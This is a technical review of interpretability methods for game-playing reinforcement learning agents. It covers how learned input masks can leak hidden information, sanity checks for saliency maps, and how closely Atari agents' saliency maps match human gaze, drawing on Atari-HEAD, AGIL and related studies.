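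A natural-looking filler can also convey information to the agent. In Seaquest, the filler combines empty sea with the background of the oxygen bar, so a hidden bar probably looks like an empty one. An agent that has learned to surface when it runs out of air would then head upwards, and the mask would have to reveal the bar to preserve any other action. In one published example, the bar accounted for 53.51 per cent of the importance as the submarine began to dive with a full tank. The agent may well have been using its oxygen level to choose an action, but a filler with a full bar might have produced a different map. The outline of a mask can convey information too, because the mask network processes the whole frame before selecting what to hide.

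Unfamiliar input also complicates the most striking result from Duckietown. Yang and colleagues trained a new agent on a road with no yellow line, then fitted an action-matching mask to it. The mask still highlighted the yellow line in test frames. They conclude that the attention was irrelevant, since the agent's decisions "obviously" had nothing to do with a line it had never seen. But a network can respond to features that were absent from its training, and a bright new stripe could shift the steering a little. The mask would then have to include the stripe to reproduce the action. It would be faithful to the policy's behavior on those frames but would reveal nothing about what the policy had learned to use.

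Bassan and colleagues train a classifier on masked images so that such inputs are not new to it. Their network classifies an image and selects a region sufficient for that answer. It then receives the masked image and must give the same answer, with a penalty for selecting large regions. The same approach could work for agents, but it would produce a new policy, whose masks would not explain the original one.

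## How a mask can pass on information it appears to remove

Training a policy on masked frames makes those frames familiar to it, but also lets it learn from the mask itself. If the network that makes the mask receives the whole frame, the position of the visible region can indicate which action to take, regardless of what the region contains. This is the simplest form of mask leakage, and a hard mask does not prevent it.

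### A blank corner as a signal

Suppose a ten-by-ten grid divides a Pong frame into 100 patches. A mask network receives the whole frame, reveals one patch, and blacks out the rest. The policy receives only the masked frame, and the two networks train together to win points.

The mask network and the policy could learn a simple code in which the mask network reveals an empty patch in the left corner when the paddle should go up and in the right corner when it should go down. Pong's background is brown, so the policy receives a brown square on black and only has to learn which side goes with which action. It can play well without receiving a single pixel of the ball, because the mask network is in effect choosing the moves.

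A choice among N options can carry up to log₂ N bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Choosing one of 100 patches can carry up to 6.64 bits per frame. That is enough to identify one of the 18 actions on an Atari joystick, which takes 4.17 bits, or one of Pong's six actions, which takes 2.58. The patch's position could instead give the ball's height to within about two pixels on a screen 210 pixels high. With two visible patches, there are 4,950 possible pairs, which can carry up to 12.27 bits.

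A penalty on the size of the mask makes the problem worse, because showing both the ball and the agent's paddle usually takes at least two patches, while the code takes only one.

A viewer would probably be suspicious of a bright blank corner. But the mask network could just as well encode "up" by revealing the agent's own paddle and "down" by revealing the opponent's. Every overlay would then highlight a sensible object, and a viewer might conclude that the agent checks its opponent before moving down.

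### One pixel per digit

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved that training can favour such codes. They studied methods that jointly train a selector network, which chooses which parts of the input to show, and a predictor network, which predicts the label from those parts. Suppose the input fully determines the label, there are no more labels than input features, and the penalty rises with every feature shown. Then the best solution to the training problem shows at most one feature.

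The proof counts masks. With D features, the number of masks that show at most n of them is

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, n)

where C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i features from D. A code needs at least as many masks as there are labels. Showing nothing gives only one mask, but allowing one feature gives D + 1, which is enough. In the Pong example, that makes 101 masks for 18 actions. The proof covers prediction of labels, so it applies most directly to a policy that imitates recorded actions. An agent trained on reward could use the same code, but the proof does not guarantee that the code would be its best solution.

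Real networks do learn these codes. Jethani and colleagues trained several methods on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. With one method, L2X, the predictor received a single pixel per image and still classified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a network given the full images.

To measure how much the visible pixels alone revealed about the digit, the researchers trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on images with a random half of the pixels hidden. Random masks have no connection with the digit, so EVAL-X could not learn to infer the digit from the mask itself. They then tested it on images masked by each method. Their remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks in the same way, then uses it to train the selector. The two can also train at the same time, as long as the predictor never learns from the selector's masks. BASE-X is a control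 that uses REAL-X's optimisation procedure but trains both networks jointly.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The pixels L2X selected identified the digit little better than a guess among ten. The most useful comparison is between BASE-X and REAL-X, because the gap suggests that the improvement came from separate training rather than a better optimiser. BASE-X had learned to signal some 1s and 7s by showing few or no pixels.

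The EVAL-X figures may exaggerate the leak somewhat. EVAL-X was trained on images with a random half of their 784 pixels hidden, so practically none were as empty as L2X's, which keep just one pixel. In a smaller test with 11 features, the researchers trained a separate network for each of the 2,048 possible subsets, and EVAL-X's scores were only slightly too low compared with those from these networks.

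They also tested the methods on recognising an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0 per cent with its own predictor to 54.0 per cent with EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the visible parts were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X came first almost every time, with an average rank of 1.08, and L2X had the worst average, 3.57. These rankings show that REAL-X's masks made sense to experts, but the EVAL-X scores are better evidence about leakage.

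### Switches that never appear in the mask

A leak is harder to notice when every visible region is relevant. For example, a Seaquest agent's mask might show the surface of the water when oxygen is low and the nearest enemy otherwise. The policy could then infer whether oxygen is low from which object is visible. A viewer would conclude that the agent ignores its oxygen, because the mask always hides the oxygen bar.

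Jethani and colleagues call such inputs control-flow features, because they control which other inputs matter. In three artificial datasets, the sign of one number determined which of two groups of numbers produced the label. REAL-X included the control-flow feature every time. The three jointly trained methods included it between 24 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on the method and dataset.

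Separate training does not always solve this problem. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give an example with three random bits, a, b and c. The label has a 90 per cent chance of matching a if c is 1, and of matching b if c is 0. A mask limited to one bit can show whichever of a and b currently matters. Someone who knows this rule can predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy. Someone who knows only the value of the visible bit can reach 70 per cent, since any given bit matters half the time and is useless otherwise. The 20-point difference comes from c, which the mask reveals through its choice of bit without ever showing it.

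EVAL-X gives this mask a better score than one that always shows c, because c alone gives no information about the label. REAL-X has the same weakness when its masks must be very small. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determined which of two animal pictures gave the label. When REAL-X could show only one patch, it showed the relevant animal and hid the colour in every image.

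Their own score, STRIPE-X, is EVAL-X minus a penalty for any information that the choice of mask adds to the visible values. It ranked all three kinds of leaking mask they constructed below the non-leaking masks. However, it relies on trained networks to estimate that information, so a poor estimate could give a good mask a low score or a bad mask a high one.

The same fault can appear without joint training. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge short film reviews and select every word its judgement depended on. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap two adjectives. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 selected the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective did so.

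### Checking the mask without the policy

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an exact condition for a mask that does not leak. The probability of choosing a mask may depend only on the values it shows, and not on the label or anything it hides. Researchers can therefore look for a leak by changing the hidden part of a frame and running the mask network again. If the mask changes, it carries information about the hidden part.

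The blank-corner code fails this test because two Pong frames can have the same empty left corner but different ball positions, and the mask network reveals that corner in only one of them. A mask that always shows the patch containing the ball passes if there is exactly one ball, because the visible patch is enough to explain why the mask network selected it.

Oosterhuis and colleagues tested existing methods on a problem with ten binary features, small enough to calculate the best accuracy possible without leakage at each mask size. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and a fourth method, TabNet, all beat that limit, so they must have leaked information.

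This is consistent with the good results for REAL-X because separate training blocks only arbitrary codes. The selector still receives the whole input and can pick whatever evidence leads the predictor to the right answer. Suppose a Pong policy trained on random masks has learned to move up whenever it receives only its own paddle, low on the screen. If the ball is also low but slightly above the paddle, "up" is correct, and a mask showing only the paddle will produce it. The mask network has used the ball's position to determine that showing the paddle is enough, although the policy has learned no arbitrary code.

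Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method called SUWR that reveals features in steps and bases each choice only on what is already visible, so its choices cannot leak hidden values. Although SUWR must make its first choice without seeing any of the input, it classified images of clothing more accurately than REAL-X at the same mask size. A Pong agent that started each frame this way might need several patches to find the ball. If it could remember patches from earlier frames, it could look first where the ball was heading.

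### Maps and tests that leak

Maps computed for one particular answer can leak that answer too. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) shows that this can happen with popular methods such as SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM, because these methods can rank evidence for the chosen answer high and evidence against it low. Someone who sees only the top-ranked parts may give the answer a higher probability than the model did. For example, if a Pong agent chose "up" with a probability of 52 per cent, a map for "up" could make it look like the only reasonable move.

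Leakage can also spoil the tests that researchers use to compare maps. Removing pixels produces unfamiliar images, so some tests retrain a network on the altered images before measuring its accuracy. The retrained network can learn to use the shape of the removed region as a clue. *Evaluating Feature Attribution* (2022) found that this shape, rather than the values of the removed pixels, strongly affected the results. Jethani and colleagues recommend testing with a single network trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X.

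### Filler drawn from other data

The blank-corner code works only because the policy can distinguish a brown patch from the black filler. If the filler were the same brown, both masks would produce the same empty frame. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) makes a more general change. It keeps the usual masking formula but draws the filler at random from the data, so no fixed value marks a feature as hidden. The two networks can then train together, even with a soft mask.

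On artificial data much like that of Jethani and colleagues, Hide&Seek and REAL-X both identified the switch in 100 per cent of cases (the median of 20 runs), while INVASE identified it in about 51 per cent and L2X in about 58 per cent. Ellinson and colleagues had predicted close to 50 per cent for methods that fill with zero. The switch is negative half the time, so the selector can hide it in one of the two cases and let the zero stand for that case. Hide&Seek ran in five seconds, REAL-X in 76 seconds and INVASE in well over an hour.

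The mathematical guarantee requires a hard mask and filler that fits the visible features. In practice, Hide&Seek uses soft masks and draws each feature's filler independently. This worked even when the features were strongly correlated, but most of the tests used tables with a few dozen columns at most. In a game frame, independently drawn pixels could look like static, and a policy could easily learn to recognise its edge. Whole patches from other frames would be harder to recognise, but they might add a second ball to the screen.

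### Faint signals, stacked frames and memory

A soft mask leaves a faint copy of what it covers, and its values can also form a code. Over a background with a brightness of 0.3, mask values of 0.10 and 0.12 give the policy input brightnesses of 0.030 and 0.036, which both look black in an overlay. If the policy could distinguish four such levels in each of 100 patches, the mask could carry 200 bits per frame.

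Stacked frames can also pass on information that an overlay doesn't show, because the overlay usually displays only the newest of the four. If the ball is visible in the three older frames at columns 60, 64 and 68, the policy can infer that it is near column 72 even when the newest frame hides it. Separate one-patch masks on the four frames can also encode four times as much information as a single mask, or 26.6 bits.

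Recurrent memory extends this further back and can also combine small pieces of a message across frames. With one yes-or-no signal per frame, eight frames can distinguish 256 cases, more than enough to specify the ball's height to the nearest pixel.

### Which check closes which route

No single check covers all of these routes.

| Check | Route it closes or exposes | What can still get through |
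|---|---|---|
| Set low mask values to zero | Faint content under a soft mask | The mask's shape, and differences among the remaining values |
| Train the policy separately, on random masks | A code that both networks learn together | Real evidence chosen with the help of hidden content |
| Swap the hidden content under a fixed mask | Faint content, and hidden content that has spread into visible features | The mask's shape, which stays the same |
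| Swap the visible content under a fixed mask | A code in the mask's shape | Content from earlier frames |
| Reset the memory | Earlier views held in memory | Anything in the current input, including older stacked frames |

The easiest way to remove some of this information is to set low mask values to zero. *Revealing Human Attention Patterns from Gameplay Analysis for Reinforcement Learning* (Krauss and Yairi, 2025) does this for all values below 0.1 when using a mask to guide an agent. Rounding the remaining values to 1 would also remove the code carried by their different levels, but not the blank-corner code, which uses only 0 and 1.

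SSINet and VisionMask train their masks with the policy frozen, so the mask and policy cannot jointly learn a code. Training the policy with random masks would also make masked frames more familiar to it. MaDi trains its mask and policy together, so they could in principle learn a code, although MaDi has no penalty on mask size to encourage one.

If swapping the hidden content changes the action, the mask is not removing what it appears to remove. This can happen when the mask is applied to features that convolution has already mixed. The other swap keeps the mask's shape but replaces the visible patch with the patch at the same position in other frames. If the action never changes, the policy is probably responding to the shape. When the input is a stack of four frames, researchers would have to make either swap in all four.

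Resetting the memory is harder to interpret because it also erases the ball's speed, which the agent may have learned from frames where the ball was visible. Worse play therefore doesn't prove that the memory held something the mask was supposed to hide. A more informative test would mask every frame from the start of a game, then replay the game with the same masks and visible content but different hidden content. A change in the agent's actions would show that hidden content was reaching the agent.

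### What randomised weights can show

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomised-weights check that Huber and colleagues later applied to Atari agents. They tested image classifiers with it and with a second check, in which they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that hardly changes in either check cannot explain what the network learned.

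Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. Adebayo and colleagues also found that looking at the maps was a poor way to judge the methods. With integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several versions of the image, the outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. Randomisation had thoroughly scrambled the positive and negative scores within that outline, but a map that shows only the size of each score would hide this.

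This result may not count against SGQN, which makes its training masks with guided backpropagation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the check depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed a modified version of the check. An image with one object on an empty background is a weak test, since even a random network has little else to respond to. Pong frames, with a few shapes on a plain background, may have the same problem.

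Passing a randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing one. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network. The maps are therefore unlikely to be merely tracing edges, but they could still highlight the wrong regions.

The blank-corner mask would pass both checks even though it hides everything the decision depended on. Randomising the mask network would destroy the code and change the mask completely. If the networks had learned by imitating recorded actions, shuffling those actions would also change the mask.

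## How closely agents' saliency maps match human gaze

Randomising an agent's weights tests whether a saliency map depends on them. Researchers can also measure how closely the map matches where people look when they play the same game. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, using 540 PPO agents trained on six Atari games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They wanted to know whether agents learn to depend on the parts of the screen that people look at, and whether the differences explain the agents' mistakes.

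### The Atari-HEAD recordings

The human data come from an earlier project at the same university. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2019) recorded the eye movements of four amateurs playing 20 Atari games. The recordings cover 117 hours of play, with about 7.9 million actions and 329 million gaze samples. The eye tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, less than 1 per cent of the screen's width.

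Atari games normally run at 60 frames per second, and people take 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, so a recording at full speed would pair each action with a frame 15 to 18 frames after the one the player was reacting to. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues made the game wait at every frame until the player pressed a key. If the player held the key down, the game ran at 20 frames per second. This gave players time to look around. In one complicated Frostbite scene, a player made several eye movements over 1.2 seconds before acting. Players averaged about 440 points in Breakout, where an earlier study had reported a human average of 32. Their gaze in these recordings may differ from how people look at the game at full speed.

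Weak agents also get into situations that good players avoid, so most of the frames an agent encounters have no recorded human gaze. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a network for each game to predict where a person would look. Each network takes the last four frames and returns a map whose values add up to 1. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.562 with players' actual gaze on recordings held back for testing. That is good by the field's standards, but every "human map" in the main comparison is still a prediction with a fair amount of error.

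The gaze prediction accuracy figures for two games also look wrong. Guo and colleagues give a correlation of 0.666 for Ms. Pac-Man and 0.447 for Montezuma's Revenge. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of network and report almost the reverse, 0.453 and 0.683. On another measure, they report that Ms. Pac-Man has the lowest prediction accuracy of all 20 games. Guo and colleagues probably swapped two columns. If so, their gaze predictions are weakest in Ms. Pac-Man, one of the games that matter most to their analysis of failures.

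### Correlation and KL divergence

Guo and colleagues made the agents' saliency maps with the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and scaled each map to add up to 1. They used 100 frames per game, taken from a trained agent's play, and averaged the maps of five agents trained with different random seeds. Maps from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.924. The result is therefore repeatable, but a map that only traced the edges in the frame would be perfectly repeatable too.

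They compared the agent's map P with the human map Q in two ways:

CC(P, Q) = cov(P, Q) / (σ_P · σ_Q)

KL(P, Q) = Σ Q · log(ε + Q / (ε + P))

The first is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect match. It penalises an agent equally for saliency where people do not look and for missing saliency where they do. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is a sum over pixels and is 0 for a perfect match. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Q is 0 at any pixel where people do not look, so that pixel adds nothing to the sum, however bright it is on the agent's map.

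Suppose a frame has four regions, and a person divides their gaze equally between Pac-Man and a ghost.

| Map | Pac-Man | Ghost | Score | Wall | CC | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | | |
| Agent A | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Agent B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.61 |

Agent A has extra saliency on the score, while agent B has almost none on the ghost. The correlation is nearly the same for both, but the KL divergence is four times as large for agent B. Guo and colleagues wanted a measure that responds more to missing saliency than to extra saliency because gaze shows only overt attention, meaning where the eyes point. People can also attend to something without looking at it (covert attention), so an agent's map might highlight something that matters to people even though nobody looked at it.

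The KL divergence still penalizes extra saliency to some extent, because the map has to add up to 1 and saliency on the score leaves less for everything else. An agent with 0.80 on the score and 0.10 each on Pac-Man and the ghost would get 1.61, as bad as agent B's result.

KL divergence can penalize small gaps in a map severely. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues took maps of where people looked in photographs and blanked out a random quarter of the brighter pixels. The correlation with the original maps fell only from 1 to 0.85, but the KL divergence rose from 0 to 2.55. A uniform grey map, which contains no information about gaze, had a lower (better) divergence of 2.09.

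### Human-likeness and score during training

The agents' maps had an average correlation with the human maps of 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. Even an untrained network responds to conspicuous shapes, some of which people also tend to look at.

This is an increase, but the maps are still not very similar, since a correlation of 0.320 means one map accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the other. In the photographs studied by Bylinskii and colleagues, one viewer's gaze had a correlation of 0.53 with everyone else's, and a simple blob in the middle of the picture reached 0.38. Those figures do not transfer directly to games, but they show why a simple baseline matters. Guo and colleagues compared the agents' maps with maps of motion and of eye-catching colours and edges, and found that the trained agents' maps were closer to human gaze than to either. They did not test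 how well a game's average gaze map, used for every frame, would have matched the human maps.

The study's figure of 0.813 measures how closely human-likeness and game score rose together over ten points in training, not human-likeness itself. It is an average over five games, ranging from 0.664 in Breakout to 0.910 in Ms. Pac-Man, and excludes Montezuma's Revenge because the agents never scored in it. With the KL divergence, the average was 0.790, and the results for Breakout and Frostbite narrowly missed statistical significance.

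The 0.813 correlation does not show that looking at the right things made the agents play better, because two things that both increase during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other. Comparing finished agents avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues collected 24 trained models per game from six other algorithms, including DQN and A2C, and found an average correlation of 0.631 between human-likeness and score. The correlation was 0.927 in Ms. Pac-Man but only 0.298 in Frostbite, which could be due to chance. For this comparison they cut the score display out of the maps, because algorithms that estimate values tend to be sensitive to it and people seldom look at it. This makes the comparison between algorithms fairer, but it also removes one of the clearest differences between agents and people.

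Guo and colleagues also repeated the training analysis with real eye fixations on frames from human play. One measure was recall, which is the share, out of all the pixels people looked at, where the agent's saliency was above average. Recall's correlation with score was 0.88 in Freeway and 0.84 in Seaquest, but −0.46 in Frostbite. The correlation averages about 0.50 across the five games, well below 0.813. They consider their main conclusions unaffected, and most games show the same trend, but Frostbite does not fit it well.

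Agents can also score highly with different saliency maps. Beylier and colleagues compared A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN on four Atari games and found that saliency profiles differed clearly between algorithms in every game, even where scores were similar. The separation statistic R was between 0.80 and 0.93, close to its maximum of 1.

### Discount factors

Guo and colleagues trained agents with seven discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9999 and found that, on average, the agents' saliency maps matched human gaze most closely at 0.9. At that value, a reward 20 steps away has 12 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, compared with 82 per cent at 0.99, the usual setting, and almost 100 per cent at 0.9999.

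The discount factor that gave the closest match to human gaze varied between games. It was 0.9 in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, 0.5 in Seaquest, 0.99 in Montezuma's Revenge, and either 0.5 or 0.7 in Frostbite, depending on the measure. In Freeway, 0.9 and 0.99 matched equally well. Agents with a discount factor of 0.9 scored 18 per cent more than the default agents in Ms. Pac-Man and 15 per cent more in Seaquest, although 0.99 gave the best score in most games.

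The saliency maps suggest why the match with human gaze varied with the discount factor. In Breakout, saliency was mainly on the ball at a discount factor of 0.9, on both the ball and the number of remaining lives at 0.99, and mainly on the number of lives at 0.9999. In Seaquest, agents with discount factors above 0.9 were sensitive to the oxygen bar, which Guo and colleagues describe as a distraction from more urgent threats.

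The oxygen bar matters in Seaquest because the submarine is lost if the oxygen runs out. A person can glance at the bar, remember that it is half full, and look elsewhere for a while. An agent that receives only the last few frames has to read the oxygen level from the screen each time. A faithful saliency map of such an agent should therefore highlight the bar more often than a person looks at it, and that difference would not be a fault in the agent or the map.

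### Frames before a lost life

Guo and colleagues then used the similarity between agent and human maps to diagnose the agents' mistakes. For each game except Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly, they compared 100 frames from just before an agent lost a life with ordinary frames. If the agent's map was less like the human one than usual, they blamed perception, because the agent seemed to be missing what mattered. If it was more like the human map than usual, they blamed the policy, because the agent seemed to have the right information but still acted badly.

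In Montezuma's Revenge, agents' saliency maps matched human gaze less closely before a lost life. In one example, the agent's map highlighted the bottom of a ladder, while the gaze model highlighted the player's character and an approaching enemy. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps matched human gaze more closely before a lost life. One Ms. Pac-Man agent's map highlighted Pac-Man and the ghost about to catch it, much as the human map did, but the agent still ran into the ghost.

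This diagnosis assumes that the human map shows what the agent needed and that the agent's map shows what it used, but neither is certain. An agent that mistook a dangerous ghost for an edible one would be just as sensitive to the ghost, so its map could match the human map perfectly even though its mistake was one of perception.

The blurring method is also poorly suited to separating perception from decisions. Huber and colleagues found that its maps of DQN agents depend little on the output layer. If the same is true of PPO agents, a good and a bad decision based on the same features could produce very similar maps, and many failures would look like good perception followed by a bad decision. In Huber and colleagues' uncovering test on Ms. Pac-Man, the method beat a random ordering with black filler (0.66 against 0.53) but did worse than random with noise (0.75 against 0.85).

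One problem is that the method adds up changes to every action. In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a chess program. Removing White's queen changes the prospects of every possible move, so the queen appears salient even when it plays no part in the move the program chose. Their alternative, SARFA, keeps only effects specific to the chosen move. They gave 40 fairly strong players 15 puzzles, and the players solved 57 per cent without a saliency map, 41 per cent with maps from the older method and 72 per cent with maps from SARFA.

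Puri and colleagues asked three experts to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with the experts better than the older maps did. This closer agreement does not necessarily make SARFA's maps more faithful to how the agent chooses its moves.

The results in all three games have simpler explanations. Just before Pac-Man dies, a ghost is right beside it, so the two objects that matter occupy one small part of the screen. Any map with saliency around Pac-Man will then overlap more with human gaze, whatever the agent does about the ghost. Guo and colleagues found a similar increase in late-game frames that their Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest agents had never reached, and suspected that such dangerous situations caused it. A fairer comparison would use frames in which a ghost was equally close but the agent escaped.

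In one published example from Seaquest, the agent's saliency map and the human gaze map both highlight an empty oxygen bar, but the agent fails to refill it because it is too late to reach the surface. The agent should have surfaced earlier, when the bar was running low, and a map of the last frame does not show whether it was using the bar then.

The agents in Montezuma's Revenge never scored a point, so their training gave them almost no information about which objects matter. Guo and colleagues conclude that the game is perceptually harder for agents. The rewards may instead be too hard to find, in which case an agent with excellent perception would fail too. The drop in human-likeness could also come from the gaze model, which learned from skilled players and may be less accurate on frames where a poor player is about to die.

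Guo and colleagues warn that saliency maps do not establish causes, and recommend following them up by changing the game, as Atrey and colleagues did. A map's similarity to human gaze is more useful for choosing which frames to test this way. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a researcher could remove the enemy and see whether the agent still walks to the same place.

### What gaze leaves out

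Two studies from 2026 help show how much of human play is not reflected in players' gaze. In *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making*, Krauss and Yairi (2026) trained networks on all 20 Atari-HEAD games to predict which action a person would take. They then removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

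One version removed peripheral vision by keeping only a circle around the point of gaze, about 6 degrees in radius, and replacing everything outside it with the average frame. The circle covers roughly 9 per cent of the screen used for the recordings. Other versions left out either a map of where the player was looking or three earlier views covering about the last two seconds of play.

They express each loss in accuracy as a share of the network's advantage over always guessing the most common action. If the most common action is right 30 per cent of the time and a network is right 70 per cent of the time, the network's advantage is 40 points. If its accuracy falls to 56 per cent without peripheral information, it has lost 14 of those points, or 35 per cent.

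| Information removed | Median loss across games |
|---|---|
| Periphery | 35.27–43.90% |
| Earlier views | 1.52–15.51% |
| Gaze map | 2.11–2.76% |

Each range depends on what else the network received, and earlier views mattered most when the periphery was missing. Krauss and Yairi think the larger figure, measured without the periphery, is closer to the true contribution of the past, because the periphery of the current frame often reveals what happened a moment ago. The losses varied a lot between games, and in five of them adding the gaze map made the predictions slightly worse.

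One example comes from Space Invaders. The player was looking at the aliens at the top of the screen while the ship was under a shield at the bottom, and moved the ship right to get clear of the shield. Networks given the whole frame predicted this move correctly, but those given only the area around the gaze predicted that the player would fire. A gaze map of this frame would highlight the aliens and leave out the ship and the shield, even though their positions explain the move.

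When Krauss and Yairi grouped game states by how well each network predicted the player's action, about a third fell into a group where the area around the gaze was nearly always enough to predict it. In another group, with 23 per cent of the states, accuracy was about 85 per cent with the whole frame and below 40 per cent without the periphery. Comparing saliency maps with gaze is much more reasonable for the first group than for the second.

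These percentages are only indirect evidence about human vision, because they show what helps a network predict a person's action, and the person may not have used the same information. The periphery also had an advantage because it covered about ten times the area of the centre, and Krauss and Yairi did not test a version that hid only the centre. Even so, a map that matched gaze perfectly would leave out much of what predicts people's moves. An agent whose map extends well beyond human gaze may therefore be using some of the same information as people. For the same reason, masks made from human attention need not be limited to where people looked.

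### CR-Eyes, an agent that chooses where to look

The other study, *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026), builds the limits of human vision into the agent. It divides the screen into a five-by-five grid of positions. At each step, the agent chooses both a game action and a position to look at, and it receives only the patch of the screen at that position. It keeps the last four patches as a simple working memory. Larger eye movements take more time and are penalized. The agent can also pause the game, but this is penalized too. The position of the agent's gaze therefore determines what new information it gets, which is not true of a bright spot on a saliency map.

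The researchers trained it on three games and compared it with people.

| Game | Agent without pausing | Agent with pausing | Non-expert people | Best Atari-HEAD score in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 495 | 619 | 620 | 135,000 |
| Seaquest | 20 | 68 | 156 | 64,710 |
| H.E.R.O. | 5,112 | 8,649 | 6,087 | 77,185 |

In two of the games, the agent played about as well as non-experts, but pausing helped it far less than it helped people. People mostly paused in complicated situations, while the agent mostly paused just before losing.

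Over a whole episode of Seaquest, people looked mainly at the centre of the screen, while the agent looked mainly at the upper left, where the player's submarine appears. The agent's episodes were much shorter. When Lorenz and colleagues cut the human recordings to the same length, the human and agent maps looked much more alike, but the scanpaths, the order in which the eyes move from place to place, were still quite different. In one Asterix scene, the agent kept looking at an empty area on the right while its character was in the top left corner. It also regularly missed approaching enemies.

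A map summed over an episode cannot show the order in which a player looked at things. If one player watches the ball as it approaches and the paddle as it leaves, and another does the opposite, their summed maps could be identical. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone are an "insufficient metric" for comparing how people and agents look at a game. Guo and colleagues avoid most of this problem by comparing maps frame by frame, but their measures still ignore the order in which a person looks at things within a frame.

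Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises partly because the agent lacks peripheral vision. A person can notice an enemy at the edge of the screen without looking at it, but the agent has to look directly at it. If Krauss and Yairi are right about how much the periphery contributes, an agent without peripheral vision would have to look in different places from a person to get the same information.

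## Using human attention as the agent's input mask

Guo and colleagues compared agents' saliency maps with human gaze after the agents had finished training. Researchers can also use human attention from the start, by predicting where a person would look and masking the agent's input to match. The resulting mask is easy to read and human-like by design, but it may still hide things the agent needs or show things the agent never uses.

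### AGIL and ViSaRL

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *AGIL*, applied this idea to imitation learning, in which an agent learns to predict the actions people took in recorded play. They recorded three amateurs playing eight Atari games and trained a network to predict the players' gaze. The agent multiplies each frame by the predicted gaze map, which dims the areas where a person would probably not look. One channel processes this masked frame and another processes the original, and the agent averages their outputs before choosing an action. Zhang and colleagues kept the original frame because people remember things they are no longer looking at, and a masked frame would lose that information.

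With the gaze map, the share of actions the network predicted correctly rose from 46.0 to 61.6 per cent in Seaquest and from 54.6 to 70.6 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, but it did not improve in Freeway or Riverraid. Game scores rose in all eight games, for example from 1.6 to 19.9 in Breakout. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gaze shows which of two identical enemies a player is going for, but the gaze network works only from the game's images, so it has no direct information about a player's intentions. A simpler explanation may be that the gaze map indicates motion, such as which way a ball is moving, because the gaze network receives four frames and a measure of motion, while the policy network, as the paper describes it, receives only the current frame. This would fit the large gain in Breakout.

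The other channel always carries the whole frame, so something in a dark area of the gaze map may still determine the agent's action. The policy could even ignore the masked channel. The map therefore shows where a person would probably look, but not which parts of the frame the agent uses.

A later experiment suggests that such agents do use what the gaze map dims. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on 15 Atari games with their own recordings, training eight agents per game for each method. In one version, they added a marker of the player's previous action to each frame. Players often repeat an action, so an imitation agent can predict many recorded moves by copying the marker, but it then plays badly. People have no reason to look at the marker, so a gaze map should dim it. Yet AGIL scored lower with the marker than without it in 14 of the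 15 games. In Q*bert, its score fell from 8,393 to 3,435, a drop similar to plain imitation's (8,646 to 3,597). In Alien, AGIL lost far less than plain imitation did, so the gaze channel does sometimes help.

Averaged over the 15 games, AGIL beat plain imitation by 3.5 per cent without the marker and 8.0 per cent with it, far less than in the original experiments. This fits the small effect of gaze maps in the later study by Krauss and Yairi. *Selective Eye-gaze Augmentation To Enhance Imitation Learning In Atari Games* (2020) describes an agent with a learned gate that controls when it uses the gaze map, and reports better results than AGIL. To interpret the map, an observer of that agent would also need to know whether the gate was open.

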